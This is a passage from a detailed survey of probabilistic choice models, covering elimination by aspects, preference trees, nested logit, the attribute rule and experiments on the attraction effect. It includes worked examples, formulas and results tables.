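Restle's rule explains the gap by overlap: the same difference in size is harder to detect when the two rectangles also differ in more irrelevant ways. If the larger rectangle exceeds each of the others by the same total weight, 85 per cent implies that the aspects separating it from the similar rectangle weigh about 1.4 times that excess, and 67 per cent implies that those separating it from the other rectangle weigh about 2.9 times the excess.

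The same thing happens with money. In 2012 Soltani, De Martino and Camerer had 21 students at Caltech choose between simple lotteries, and adjusted a risky and a safe lottery for each student until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then added a third lottery that was better than the safe one in every respect. Students chose it over the safe lottery 95 per cent of the time, but over the risky one only 78 per cent of the time. When the added lottery was instead worse than the safe one in every respect, students chose the safe lottery over it 96 per cent of the time and the risky one over it 67 per cent of the time. These choices have the same structure as the example of Paris, Rome and the extra dollar. EBA with thresholds as aspects predicts 100 per cent instead of 95 and 96, because a lottery that is worse in every respect has no aspect that the better one lacks.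 The theory therefore has to allow for occasional mistakes, as Görür and colleagues found with the free dollar.

He and Natenzon give a third case, from biology. Female túngara frogs choose mates by their calls, and in an experiment by Lea and Ryan they preferred call B to call A in 63 per cent of trials, A to C in 84 per cent, and B to C in 69 per cent. The last figure violates strong transitivity, which requires at least 84 per cent, but satisfies moderate transitivity, which requires only 63.

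Moderate transitivity becomes a strict condition as the number of options grows. He and Natenzon assume that the winner of each pair is known and that the wins are transitive, then count the possible rankings of the pairs from most to least decisive. With three options there are six rankings, and moderate transitivity rules out two of them. With four options it leaves less than a quarter of the rankings, and with five less than a seventeenth. If x beats y and y beats z 95 per cent of the time, weak transitivity would allow x to beat z only 51 per cent of the time, whereas EBA predicts at least 95 per cent. Experiments on pairs can therefore refute EBA, and the one with Mellers's three gambles counts against it.

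### The multiplicative inequality

Regularity puts a ceiling on how often people choose an option from a large set. A different condition puts a floor under it. Sattath and Tversky (1976), in *Unite and Conquer*, introduced the *multiplicative inequality*, according to which, for any option x in both A and B,

P(x | A and B combined) ≥ P(x | A) · P(x | B).

The right-hand side is the probability that a person chooses x from A and then, on a separate occasion, from B. Sattath and Tversky showed that EBA always satisfies this condition. McCausland and Marley (2024), in *On the Multiplicative Inequality*, combine the condition with regularity in an example. Suppose people choose x over y, x over z, and y over z two thirds of the time each. When all three are available, x's share must then lie between 4/9 and 2/3, y's between 2/9 and 1/3, and z's between 1/9 and 1/3.

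Under EBA, when all the pairs are even, as with the car and the two buses, each option must have a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. The car's 0.476 is close to the upper limit, and each bus's 0.262 is close to the lower one. When the buses are identical, the probabilities are exactly 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. Similarity between two options therefore cannot raise the third's probability above 1/2 as long as the pairs stay even.

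To see why EBA obeys the inequality, suppose that each aspect comes to mind at an independent random time, exponentially distributed with the aspect's weight as its rate, so that heavier aspects tend to come sooner. The order of arrival then has the same probabilities as the list of successive draws. Option x beats y if the first aspect to arrive that only one of them has belongs to x. Whichever rivals x faces, its chances can therefore only improve if one of its own aspects arrives earlier or an aspect it lacks arrives later. Winning from A and winning from B thus depend on the same independent times, and a change in any one time that favors x in one set cannot hurt it in the other. Two such events are never negatively correlated, so the probability that x wins from both sets, and hence from the two combined, is at least the product of the separate probabilities.

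By a similar argument, the inequality holds for every random utility model in which the options have independent values, because a high value for x helps it against every other option. Logit is one of these models, so the inequality cannot be used to distinguish it from EBA, but some other random utility models violate it. McCausland and Marley recount a 1974 example by Ruth Corbin and Marley, in which a researcher has one position to fill and three candidates. Half of the time he wants a graduate student and ranks them x, y, z. The other half he wants a research assistant and ranks them z, y, x. Candidate y beats each of the others half of the time, so the inequality requires the researcher to choose y from all three at least a quarter of the time, but he never chooses y because it is always second.

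EBA cannot describe this researcher, whatever aspects the candidates are given. If y sometimes beats x, then y must have an aspect that x lacks. When choosing among all three, the researcher will sometimes draw that aspect first, which eliminates x. Then y gets the job immediately if z lacks the aspect too, and half of the time if z has it, since only y and z remain. The example is quite ordinary, because many people choose for one of two opposed purposes and find a compromise second best for both. It shows that EBA covers only some of the ways in which a person's rankings can vary.

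McCausland and Marley prove that any set of pairwise probabilities is compatible with some choice probabilities for larger sets that satisfy the multiplicative inequality. Testing the inequality therefore requires choices from three or more options, while pairs are enough to test moderate transitivity. McCausland, Marley and several collaborators ran such tests on the choices of individual people in 2014 and 2020. They found that all but a few participants' choices were consistent with some random utility model. The evidence on the multiplicative inequality varied widely, supporting it for some people and counting against it for others. The assumption that people's rankings vary from one occasion to the next thus did better in these experiments than the more specific assumption that the rankings come from eliminating options by aspects.

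## Preference trees and nested logit, 1979 to 2017

Elimination by aspects has too many weights for most practical uses. Any group of options may share an aspect that the others lack, so n options can require 2^n − 2 weights, one for every possible group except the empty one and the full set. Hauser's *Agendas and Consumer Choice* (1986) gives the count as 1,022 for ten options and about 1.5 × 10^48 for the 160 brands of car then on the market. Logit needs only one value per option. In *Preference Trees* (1979), Tversky and Shmuel Sattath proposed a compromise that keeps the elimination process but allows only aspects that fit on a tree.

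### Trees of aspects

In a *preference tree*, each option is a path from the root to a leaf, and each segment between two forks represents an aspect or several aspects that always occur together. In Hauser's example, cars first divide into Japanese and American, the Japanese cars into Hondas and Toyotas, and the Hondas into the Civic and the Accord. Two cars share only the aspects that come before their paths separate.

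A preference tree with n options has at most 2n − 2 branches, each with one weight, so ten options need at most 18 weights. Having fewer weights than unrestricted EBA also makes the model easier to refute. With three options, a tree has only three free ratios of weights to fit the five independent choice probabilities, while unrestricted EBA has five.

A tree cannot represent options that overlap crosswise. Suppose a shop sells televisions as consoles or portables, each in colour or in black and white. The colour console shares one aspect with the colour portable and another with the black-and-white console. If the tree divides consoles from portables first, colour must appear on two separate branches, and the model treats it as two unrelated aspects. Hauser mentions a similar problem with Hondas built in the United States, which would not fit the tree of cars if buyers thought of them as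 American.

### Hierarchical elimination

A tree also suggests a simpler way to choose. The person starts at the root, and at each fork she takes a branch with probability proportional to the total weight of everything on it, including the aspects beyond later forks. If W(b) is that total for branch b,

P(b) = W(b) / Σ W(c),

where the sum runs over the branches c that leave the same fork. The probability of an option is the product of these probabilities along its path. For the traveller with a car that weighs 10 and two buses that share 9 and have 1 each of their own, the bus branch weighs 11. She takes a bus with probability 11/21 and then picks either colour half of the time, which gives each bus 5.5/21, as EBA does.

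Tversky and Sattath proved that this rule, *hierarchical elimination*, agrees with EBA on every preference tree. Under EBA, the probability that the first aspect a person draws lies on a given branch is proportional to the branch's total weight. Drawing that aspect eliminates every option on the other branches. If the aspect is the one at the start of the branch, all the options on that branch survive, and she draws again among them. If it lies further along, she has in effect already made that next draw. Either way, her choice within the branch has the same probabilities as if only those options had been offered, and the same reasoning applies at every later fork.

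The same choice probabilities can therefore come from two different mental processes. Under EBA, the traveller may take the red bus because it is red, without deciding between buses and cars, whereas under hierarchical elimination she always makes that decision first. *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2017) recounts that Tversky and Sattath expected free elimination where a choice has no natural order, as with restaurants and films, and hierarchical elimination where it has one, as when someone decides between the train and the plane before looking at a timetable.

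### Tests against Luce's rule

Tversky and Sattath applied the tree to choices among political parties, academic disciplines, shades of grey and the celebrities from Rumelhart and Greeno's experiment, where politicians, athletes and film stars make three obvious branches. Batley and Daly (2006), in *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models*, describe the two tests they used. One is a likelihood ratio test, which asks whether the tree fits better than Luce's rule by more than its additional weights would achieve by chance. The other requires no fitting. Suppose that x and y are on one branch, z is on another, and people choose x over y at least half of the time. A tree then implies the *trinary condition*:

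odds of x over y ≥ (odds of x over z) / (odds of y over z) ≥ 1.

Luce's rule requires the odds of x over y to equal the odds of x over z divided by the odds of y over z. In a tree where x and y share aspects that z lacks, the direct odds of x over y are a/b, where a and b are the weights of the aspects unique to x and y. When each is compared with z, the weight s of their shared aspects also counts, so the ratio of their odds against z is (a + s)/(b + s), which is closer to 1. The preference between two similar options therefore looks stronger when they are compared directly than when each is compared with a third option.

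Tversky and Russo's rectangles satisfy the condition. The inmates chose the largest rectangle over the similar one 85 per cent of the time, which gives direct odds of 5.7. They chose the largest over the differently shaped one 67 per cent of the time and split evenly between the similar one and the differently shaped one, which gives a middle quantity of 2.0. A tree reproduces all three results if the differently shaped rectangle has a weight of 100, the two similar rectangles share aspects with a weight of 78, and their own aspects have weights of 125 for the larger and 22 for the smaller. When all three rectangles are offered, the tree predicts that people would choose the largest 59 per cent of the time, the differently shaped one 31 per cent and the smaller similar one 10 per cent.

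*A Combined Simply Scalable and Tree-Based Preference Model* (Lehmann and Moore, 1991) combined Luce's rule and a strict tree in one formula with fewer parameters than hierarchical elimination. In a small illustration, it predicted preferences among soft drinks significantly better than Luce's rule. All these comparisons are with Luce's rule, which is a weak rival when options clearly fall into groups.

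### When the order of decisions matters

People often have to make a choice in an order set by others. A hiring committee settles on a subfield and then compares the candidates within it, and a holidaymaker may have to pick a tour company months before picking a tour. Hauser calls such an order an *agenda*. He applies EBA to agendas by assuming, as Tversky and Sattath did, that the probability of picking a group is the sum of the probabilities its members would have if every option were available. The person then chooses within the group by EBA.

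If the traveller must first decide between the car and the buses, her probability of driving stays at 0.476. If a booking site instead makes her choose first between "car or red bus" and "blue bus", she picks the first group with probability 15.5/21. She is then equally likely to pick the car or the red bus, so she drives with probability 0.369. Tversky and Sattath proved that an agenda does not change the choice probabilities of a preference tree if its groups are compatible with the branches.

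Hauser extended this result to sets like the televisions, which offer every combination of certain features. He proved that, except for special values of the weights, these are the only two cases in which an agenda has no effect on EBA. In other cases the effect can be large. In his example, console weighs 0.251, portable 0.249, colour 0.499 and black and white 0.001. A buyer choosing among all four sets takes the black-and-white portable about once in a thousand times. If she first has to choose between two pairs, one of which contains the black-and-white portable and the colour console, she picks this pair half of the time because the colour console is so popular. The two sets in the pair share no aspects, so the portable then wins with probability 0.249 + 0.001, or one quarter, which raises its overall probability to one in eight. An agenda that separates consoles from portables, or colour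 from black and white, would have left it at one in a thousand.

Luce's rule is the only one that no top-down agenda can affect, so researchers can also reject it by finding a single such agenda that changes people's choices. Tournaments, in which a person compares options in pairs and then compares the winners, change the probabilities under both Luce's rule and EBA. Hauser shows that if each option combines one of two features with one of two others, settling the easier comparison first helps the option that is better on both counts. For example, suppose that people prefer one size 75 per cent of the time, prefer one colour 60 per cent of the time, and give the two sizes together two thirds as much weight as the two colours. Under EBA they choose the best combination 45 per cent of the time. In a tournament, they choose it 46 per cent of the time if the first round compares sizes and 43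 per cent if it compares colours.

An agenda can even break regularity, which EBA by itself always satisfies. In another of Hauser's examples, one tour company offers two trips to Japan, one of them with free drinks on the flight. A second company offers the same flight to Japan without the drinks, and nobody chooses it. The second company then adds a trip to Hong Kong. Customers who must pick a company first now have a reason to pick the second one, and the probability that they choose its Japan trip rises from 0 to 0.93. The size of the jump depends on Hauser's assumption that customers compare the companies only by what one has and the other lacks, which here is free drinks against Hong Kong. The direction is still plausible, because people do pay to keep their options open.

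### Nested logit

Economists arrived at trees from random utility. In 1978 McFadden described a family of models, the generalised extreme value models, in which the errors of different options can be correlated. The most popular member is *nested logit*. The analyst sorts the options into groups, or nests, and gives each nest N a number λ_N, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. The probability of an option x in nest N is then

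P(x | A) = P(N) · exp(u(x)/λ_N) / S_N, where S_N = Σ exp(u(y)/λ_N) over every y in N,

and the probability of the nest is

P(N) = (S_N)^λ_N / Σ (S_M)^λ_M, where the sum runs over all the nests M.

The fraction in the first line is ordinary logit inside the nest, with λ_N as the temperature. The second line is logit between nests, and λ_N determines how much an additional member adds to a nest. Suppose that the car and the buses all have the value u = 0 and that the buses form a nest. The car then counts as 1 and the two buses together count as 2^λ, so

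P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ).

When λ is 1, the model reduces to plain logit and the probability of choosing the car is one third. It rises to 0.41 when λ is 0.5 and approaches one half as λ approaches 0. The random utility errors of two options in the same nest have a correlation of 1 − λ^2, so when λ is near 0, the two buses appeal to the traveller on the same days.

Nested logit can have several levels, with nests inside nests. *Cross-nested logit* lets an option belong to more than one nest, with shares that add up to 1. A colour console could then belong half to the consoles and half to the colour sets, which no tree allows.

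### Random values for aspects

EBA is a random utility model too, but it had no theory of errors like the one behind logit until Kohli and Jedidi supplied one in 2015. In 1981 McFadden wrote that EBA had considerable potential for econometric work, because each draw of an aspect has the form of a logit choice. He also thought its psychological basis gave economists little guidance on how the weights should depend on measurable quantities such as price.

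In their derivation, an aspect k with weight w(k) has the random value

U(k) = ln w(k) + e(k),

where the errors e(k) are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution that also underlies logit. On each occasion the person draws one value for every aspect, and the order of these values gives her the list of aspects that she works down. By the standard logit result, aspect k comes first with probability w(k) / Σ w(j). The aspect that comes second follows the same formula with the first one left out, and so on down the list.

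Many lists lead to the same eliminations, and their probabilities have to add up to the EBA formula. The four aspects of Debreu's recordings (Debussy, the symphony and a feature of each Beethoven) can come in 24 orders. Six orders put Debussy first, and their probabilities sum to the weight of Debussy divided by the total weight. In three orders, the symphony comes first and the feature of the first Beethoven comes before that of the second. Debussy can take any of the three remaining places in these orders, because it no longer affects the choice. Their probabilities sum to

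[w(symphony) / total weight] · [w(feature 1) / (w(feature 1) + w(feature 2))],

which is what EBA gives for drawing the symphony and then the first feature. Kohli and Jedidi prove that this works for any set of aspects.

A single draw fixes a person's priorities until the next occasion, which fits Tversky's idea that she is in one state of mind throughout a choice. Drawing fresh values after every elimination would give the same probabilities with less effort, but low price could then be the least important aspect to her in one round and the most important in the next.

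The derivation shows that EBA and logit both use independent Gumbel errors, but logit attaches them to options and EBA attaches them to aspects. In EBA, two buses have correlated chances of being chosen because the value of their shared aspect, "bus", is drawn once for both. The derivation also lets researchers estimate the weights with methods developed for logit and make them depend on travel times or incomes.

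### Are the two trees the same model?

Researchers differed for decades on how preference trees relate to nested logit. Tversky and Sattath wrote that the two models were close but did not coincide. McFadden took the choice probabilities for pairs from a set of three options and worked out what each model then implied for the choice among all three. The results were so similar that he called the models "for all practical purposes indistinguishable". Batley and Daly, who quote both views, concluded in 2006 that the models are formally equivalent for three options and that the result extends to larger trees.

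Their proof matches the two models one fork at a time. Let x and y share aspects of weight s and have aspects of weights a and b to themselves. The choice inside the nest agrees if exp(u(x)/λ) = a and exp(u(y)/λ) = b. The choice between the nest and the third option agrees if the value of the nest also includes the term

V = log(a + b + s) − λ log(a + b).

This works for any λ between 0 and 1, and also for λ = 1, where nested logit becomes plain logit. Plain logit can match any positive probabilities on a single choice set, because each option's value can be set to the logarithm of its probability. A match on one set is therefore weak evidence that the models describe the same behaviour.

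The term V contains the weights of both x and y. Batley and Daly point out that one option's utility would then depend on the attributes of another, contrary to random utility theory, and they use the remaining freedom in choosing the weights to remove the term. But if y is no longer available, b becomes 0, and the parameters that made the two models match generally no longer do. The equivalence holds for each choice set separately, and the parameters may have to change from one set to the next. Kohli and Jedidi's 2017 theorem covers trees with any number of levels and similarly leaves an arbitrary constant at each level.

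Choices within the three pairs of rectangles determine both the tree's weights and the parameters of nested logit, with λ at 0.41. With these parameters fixed, the tree gives the differently shaped rectangle 30.8 per cent of choices among all three, and nested logit gives it 31.5 per cent. Tversky and Sattath were therefore right that the models do not coincide, but McFadden was also right that such differences hardly matter in practice, since detecting this one reliably would take more than 10,000 choices.

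The two later papers seem to contradict each other on cross-nested logit. Kohli and Jedidi claim that a preference tree can represent it, while Batley and Daly find that EBA and nested models are fully equivalent only when there is no cross-nesting. Batley and Daly's conclusion is safer. Kohli and Jedidi obtain their result by putting a copy of an option in every nest it partly belongs to and adding up the probabilities of the copies. This reproduces the choice probabilities, but the result is not a preference tree in Tversky and Sattath's sense, where each option has one path. It is also not EBA on the original options, because a person who draws the aspect of one nest would reject everything in the other nests, including the copies of the same option.

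### A third bus

Near-duplicates show how far apart the models can move. Set the weight of the car and of each bus to 1, and let θ be the overlap share of the buses. With two buses, the car's probability is 1/(3 − θ) under the tree and 1/(1 + 2^λ) under nested logit. These are equal when 2^λ = 2 − θ, or

λ = log2(2 − θ).

When the overlap share is 0.9, λ is about 0.1375, and both models give the car a choice probability of 0.476. Both also predict an even split in each of the three pairs, so no experiment on choices among these three options could distinguish the models.

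With a third bus in another colour and the same parameters, the buses count as 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.2 options under the tree, so the car's probability is 1/2.2, or 0.455. Under nested logit they count as 3^0.1375, or 1.163 options, so the car's probability is 1/2.163, or 0.462. The gap is small but grows quickly with more buses.

| Model | 2 buses | 3 buses | 9 buses | 100 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
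| Tree, θ = 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.019 |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.585 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.217 | 0.063 |
| Tree, θ = 0.9 | 0.476 | 0.455 | 0.357 | 0.084 |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.1375 | 0.476 | 0.462 | 0.425 | 0.347 |

In the preference tree, each bus adds the same amount to the buses' combined weight, because its colour is one more aspect that the traveller might draw first. In nested logit, n buses count as n^λ options, so each new bus adds less than the one before. To match the tree at an overlap share of 0.9, λ would have to rise from 0.14 with two buses to 0.27 with nine and 0.52 with a hundred.

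If colour means almost nothing to the traveller, she should still drive nearly half the time, and nested logit's prediction is much closer to this than the tree's. If she sometimes chooses by colour alone, the tree describes her choices better. Researchers cannot tell which model is better from data on a single choice set or on pairs. Even plain logit fits the bus problem well when every traveller sees the same three vehicles, so Kohli and Jedidi recommend offering people the same pair of options in several sets and varying the other options.

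Batley and Daly are more pessimistic. Because they allow the parameters to adjust, they doubt that choice probabilities can ever distinguish elimination from utility maximisation on a tree, and they look to other kinds of evidence. They add that some people in a sample may eliminate options while others weigh them all up, or that one person may eliminate most of the options and then weigh up the rest. Adding near-duplicates one at a time would at least separate the two formulas, if we assume that people's values stay the same as the set of options grows.

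### Travel between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne

Kohli and Jedidi compared the models on data from 210 people who made non-business trips between three Australian cities and could drive, fly, or take a train or bus. In the tree they chose, the three ground options share one aspect, and the train and car share another. The nested logit model has the same groups.

Without any information about the trips, the tree and nested logit fitted equally well, each with a log-likelihood of −283.76. Kohli and Jedidi take this as confirmation that the models are equivalent, but it is weak evidence, because using the overall shares of the four options as every traveller's choice probabilities gives exactly the same figure. Those shares were about 27.6 per cent for the plane, 30.0 for the train, 14.3 for the bus and 28.1 for the car, and plain logit with three constants can reproduce them too.

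Kohli and Jedidi next added trip cost, time in the vehicle, waiting time, number of companions and household income. In the tree, these variables change the weight of each option's unique aspects, and in the logit models they change the option's value. Kohli and Jedidi fitted each model to a random 90 per cent of the travellers, used it to predict the choices of the rest, and repeated this a hundred times.

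| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Correct predictions, fitted travellers | Correct predictions, held-out travellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 9 | −174.22 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Nested logit | 11 | −169.11 | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Preference tree | 11 | −150.74 | 81.3% | 81.6% |

The tree and nested logit differ here because the travellers faced different trips. In the tree, the aspect "ground" has the same weight for everyone. If all the ground journeys on a route are slow, the train, bus and car have less weight of their own, so the shared aspect makes up more of their total and they become closer substitutes. In nested logit, λ is the same for every trip. Kohli and Jedidi show that a nested logit model could reproduce the tree exactly only if its λ varied with times, incomes and the other variables.

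The models' forecasts also differ. If trains became 10 per cent faster, the tree predicts that their share would rise by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 3.6 under nested logit and 3.0 under logit. The tree also predicts that 60 per cent of the new passengers would otherwise have driven, compared with just over 40 per cent in the other two models.

The evidence for the tree is encouraging, but it comes from one small sample. Each held-out group had 21 people, so the tree's lead over logit was fewer than two correct predictions per group. All hundred groups were drawn from the same 210 travellers. Kohli and Jedidi had also chosen the grouping by comparing fits on the full sample, so the held-out travellers had already influenced the models used to predict their choices. Nested logit fitted better with a different grouping, which put the private car and the plane together and separated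 them from public transport on the ground. However, its estimates of λ then exceeded 1, and such values are not guaranteed to be consistent with random utility theory.

Almost all of the tree's advantage in predicting choices comes from the single aspect "ground", which alone improves on plain logit by 45.7 on the likelihood ratio test. Adding the aspect shared by train and car raises the figure only to 47.0, and this increase of 1.3 is well below the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. The effect of travel cost is not significant in any of the three models, and the tree's estimate of it even has the wrong sign. Kohli and Jedidi attribute this to missing information about which cities people travelled between. Economists normally divide the effect of time by the effect of cost to estimate what an hour is worth to travellers, but these estimates are not good enough for that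 calculation.

### The attribute rule

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer proposed a close relative of EBA in 2014, which they call the *attribute rule*. It has only one round of elimination. The person draws an attribute in proportion to its weight, as under EBA, and then picks one of the options that have it by Luce's rule:

P(x | A) = Σ [w(a) / Σ w(b)] · [η(x, a) / Σ η(y, a)].

The outer sum and the sum over b run over the attributes that at least one option in A has, and the sum over y runs over all the options in A. η(x, a) is the intensity with which x has attribute a, and it is 0 if x lacks a. For the car and the two buses, the rule gives the same probabilities as EBA when both buses have equal intensities.

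Shared attributes do not cancel under this rule, as the free dollar example shows. If the trips to Paris with and without the dollar have the attribute "Paris" with equal intensity, the traveller nearly always draws that attribute and then picks either trip with equal probability, so she turns down the dollar almost half of the time. Making the intensity 99 times higher for the trip with the dollar fixes this. The traveller then takes the dollar 99 per cent of the time, and she still chooses almost evenly when offered Rome and one of the Paris trips.

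The intensities also let the attribute rule describe choices that EBA cannot. Corbin and Marley's researcher, for example, never picks the compromise candidate y from all three. If the attributes "student" and "assistant" have equal weights, and the intensities of x, y and z are 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 for "student" and the reverse for "assistant", he would choose y exactly half the time against either rival but only about 1 per cent of the time from all three. Smaller intensities bring that figure as close to zero as one likes.

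Gul and colleagues prove that every attribute rule is a random utility model, and that attribute rules can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. Attribute rules therefore need not satisfy the multiplicative inequality, although they must still satisfy regularity. Because the rule is so general, fitting it to data requires a weight for every attribute and an intensity for each option that has it, whereas a preference tree for ten options needs only 18 numbers.

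## Later experiments and the models that answered them, 1976 to today

Preference trees and nested logit give nearly the same choice probabilities, so we cannot tell from these probabilities alone whether people eliminate options. In 1976 the psychologist John Payne recorded what people did before they chose, using an information board that kept every fact about every option, such as the rent of one flat, covered until the participant asked to see it. Someone who adds up the merits of each option needs the same facts about all of them, whereas someone who eliminates options stops asking about the ones she has rejected and so learns much more about some options than others.

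### Do people eliminate options?

In *Contingent Decision Behavior*, Payne (1982) reviews this study and several that followed it. With two options, participants mostly weighed advantages against disadvantages. With more options, they switched to elimination by aspects or to a conjunctive rule, which rejects every option that falls below a minimum on any attribute. In the 1976 study, 17 of the 18 participants made this switch, as did 14 of 25 in a 1978 study by Payne and Myron Braunstein. Adding attributes instead of options had no such effect in the 1976 study.

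Elimination therefore seems to describe how people shorten a long list better than how they choose between the last two options. This is awkward for EBA because much of the evidence for its formula comes from choices between two options, and Payne's participants usually made such choices another way. Restle's rule may still predict these choices well, but probably not because people select aspects one at a time.

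The most common explanation for the switch is that elimination takes less effort. Checking one attribute across ten flats and rejecting six of them is less work than scoring all ten. Payne points out that someone who eliminates has no ranking and may have to start again if the chosen flat turns out to be taken, whereas someone who scored them all knows which one came second. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* questions how much effort elimination saves, because the usual estimates count mental steps taken one after another, but a neural network can compute a weighted average of many facts in parallel.

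James Bettman and Pradeep Kakkar found that people look up information in whatever order the display encourages, so the layout of an information board may produce some of the behaviour that the board is used to record.

### Ranking laptops

Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, looked for signs of elimination in people's ratings. They had 69 MBA students rate 16 laptops from 1 to 100. The laptops differed in price, memory, brand, processor speed and hard drive. They then tested whether four versions of a *lexicographic* rule, which sorts options as a dictionary sorts words, could reproduce each student's ranking.

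- In the *standard* version, the student compares laptops on her most important attribute and uses the next one only to break ties.
- In the *satisficing* version, she also treats some levels of an attribute as equal, such as Dell and Compaq.
- In the *binary* version, she puts single levels in order of importance instead of whole attributes. One student ranked every Dell above all the other laptops, then sorted by price, and only then preferred Compaq to an unknown brand.
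- The *binary-satisficing* version combines the last two.

The binary lexicographic rule is EBA with a fixed order of aspects, whereas in Tversky's theory a new order is drawn for each choice. Kohli and Jedidi compared all four lexicographic rules with a linear model, which gives each attribute level a score and adds up the scores. They assigned a student to the linear model only if it fitted significantly better than the lexicographic rules.

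| Model | Students | Pairs of laptops in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 23 | 97% |
| Standard lexicographic | 14 | 90% |
| Satisficing | 28 | 94% |
| Binary | 3 | 95% |
| Binary-satisficing | 1 | 98% |

Of the 69 students, 46 fitted some lexicographic rule, although only one in five fitted the standard version. For these 46, the fitted rule predicted the position of a left-out laptop as well as the linear model did.

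Some of the two thirds of students counted as lexicographic may still have ranked the laptops by adding up scores. A sum can imitate a lexicographic rule exactly if each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights, as with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. EBA with the same weights would behave differently, since it would draw the top aspect first only about half of the time. The assignment procedure also favours the lexicographic rules when the data are too noisy to separate the models, so someone who adds up scores carelessly can easily be classed as lexicographic. In one set of simulations, Kohli and Jedidi simulated people who added up scores, then reversed a fifth of their answers at random. The most general lexicographic rule matched 71 to 74 per cent of the answers, and the linear model 74 to 76 per cent. With only a twentieth of the answers reversed, the linear model led by four to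 eight percentage points.

*Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* finds similar results in political surveys. The most common strategy was *take-the-best*, in which a person decides by the most important attribute on which the options differ. When some attributes were tied, more people appeared to weigh all the information, but take-the-best remained the most common. Across these studies, many people use only part of the information they have. There is less evidence that they draw aspects at random in proportion to fixed weights.

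### The attraction effect

An experiment on choices themselves posed a more serious problem for EBA. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. In each choice, the *target* was better on one of two attributes and the *competitor* was better on the other. Some students also saw a *decoy* that was worse than the target but still beat the competitor on one attribute.

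In the beer problem, for instance, the target cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and the competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 is worse than the target but still cheaper than the competitor. Huber and colleagues tried four positions for the decoy. The table gives the beer version of each position and the average change in the target's share across all the products in which they used that position.

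| Position of the decoy | Price | Quality | Change in target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse on the target's weak attribute | $1.80 | 40 | +13 points |
| Much worse on the target's weak attribute | $1.80 | 30 | +13 points |
| Worse on both attributes | $2.20 | 40 | +8 points |
| Worse on the target's strong attribute | $2.20 | 50 | +4 points |

Very few people chose the decoy, but the target's share rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons, by 9 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets.

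Huber and colleagues also had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later, with the decoys removed. Students had picked the target 56 per cent of the time with a decoy and picked it 53 per cent of the time without one. Of the 109 switches between target and competitor, 63 per cent were in the direction the decoy should cause. The effect was much weaker in this comparison, perhaps because students remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

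The *attraction effect* is the finding that adding an option (the decoy) that is clearly worse than one of its rivals (the target) can raise the target's choice probability. This violates regularity, and the violation is easy to see because almost nobody chooses the decoy. If nobody chooses it, the shares of the target and the competitor must still add up to 100 per cent. Under regularity, neither share can rise, so both must stay the same.

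The same result follows from the EBA formula. Let p be the weight of "costs under $2", which the target has and the competitor lacks, and let q be the weight of "quality of at least 70", which only the competitor has. Without a decoy, the student chooses the target with probability p/(p + q). The decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 brings in one more aspect that can separate the options, "quality of at least 50", which both of the other beers have. Call its weight r. If she draws the low price, the target and the decoy remain, and the target wins. If she draws the aspect with weight r, she rejects the decoy and chooses between the other two as before. Therefore

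P(target) = [p + r · p/(p + q)] / (p + q + r) = p/(p + q).

No choice of weights changes this, and neither do differences between students, because a population in which each person follows a ranking of the options also satisfies regularity. The attraction effect is therefore evidence against EBA, preference trees, nested logit, the attribute rule and every other random utility model.

It also reverses the similarity effect, since the decoy helps the target despite resembling it more than it resembles the competitor. Huber and colleagues think that a new option usually takes choices for itself, mainly from similar options, and also changes how people see the others. On this view, regularity held in earlier experiments because the new options were good enough to take many choices, which hid any change in how people saw the rest. If so, researchers who estimate the similarity effect from sets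 that contain some clearly worse options will underestimate it.

It is less clear why the decoy helps. A decoy with a quality rating of 40 widens the range on offer from 20 points to 30, which might make the competitor's 20-point lead look smaller. But a decoy rated 30 widens the range further and did not help the target more, so this cannot be the whole explanation. People may also compare the target with the decoy because that comparison is easy, and stop once they have a winner.

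In the related *compromise effect*, an option gains when a new one makes it the middle of the range. In a hypothetical example from Huber and colleagues, a shop sells camel-hair jackets for $100 and $150 and adds one for $250. Nobody buys the new jacket, but sales of the $150 jacket go up. If the middle option's share rises, as it does here, regularity fails again. If its share doesn't rise but its odds of being chosen over the cheaper jacket do, the effect violates IIA but not regularity.

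### Numbers and pictures

For three decades, marketing researchers treated the attraction effect as large and general. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, noticed that nearly all the experiments described each product by two numbers, whereas shoppers look at televisions and taste drinks. They ran 19 experiments in which people could see, taste or otherwise experience at least one attribute, or read about it in words. In one experiment, people chose between an apple and an orange, with or without a mouldy orange as a third option. Almost nobody took the mouldy orange, and the share choosing the good one hardly changed, from 62 to 63 per cent. In another, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and some also tasted a watered-down grape drink. The share choosing the normal grape drink was 53 per cent without the watered-down one and 39 per cent with it, although the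 difference could be due to chance.

None of the 19 experiments produced a significant attraction effect. Many were too small to rule one out individually. The margin of error with 187 people choosing fruit, for example, is about 14 points. Pooling the experiments gives about 4,600 choices, in which the target lost about 5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 3, and the decoy took about 7. An average gain of 9 points, like the one in 1982, is therefore very unlikely for products of this kind. The pooled loss fits the older view that an added option takes choices from the one it resembles, but it would also fit the decoy taking choices from both options in proportion to their shares.

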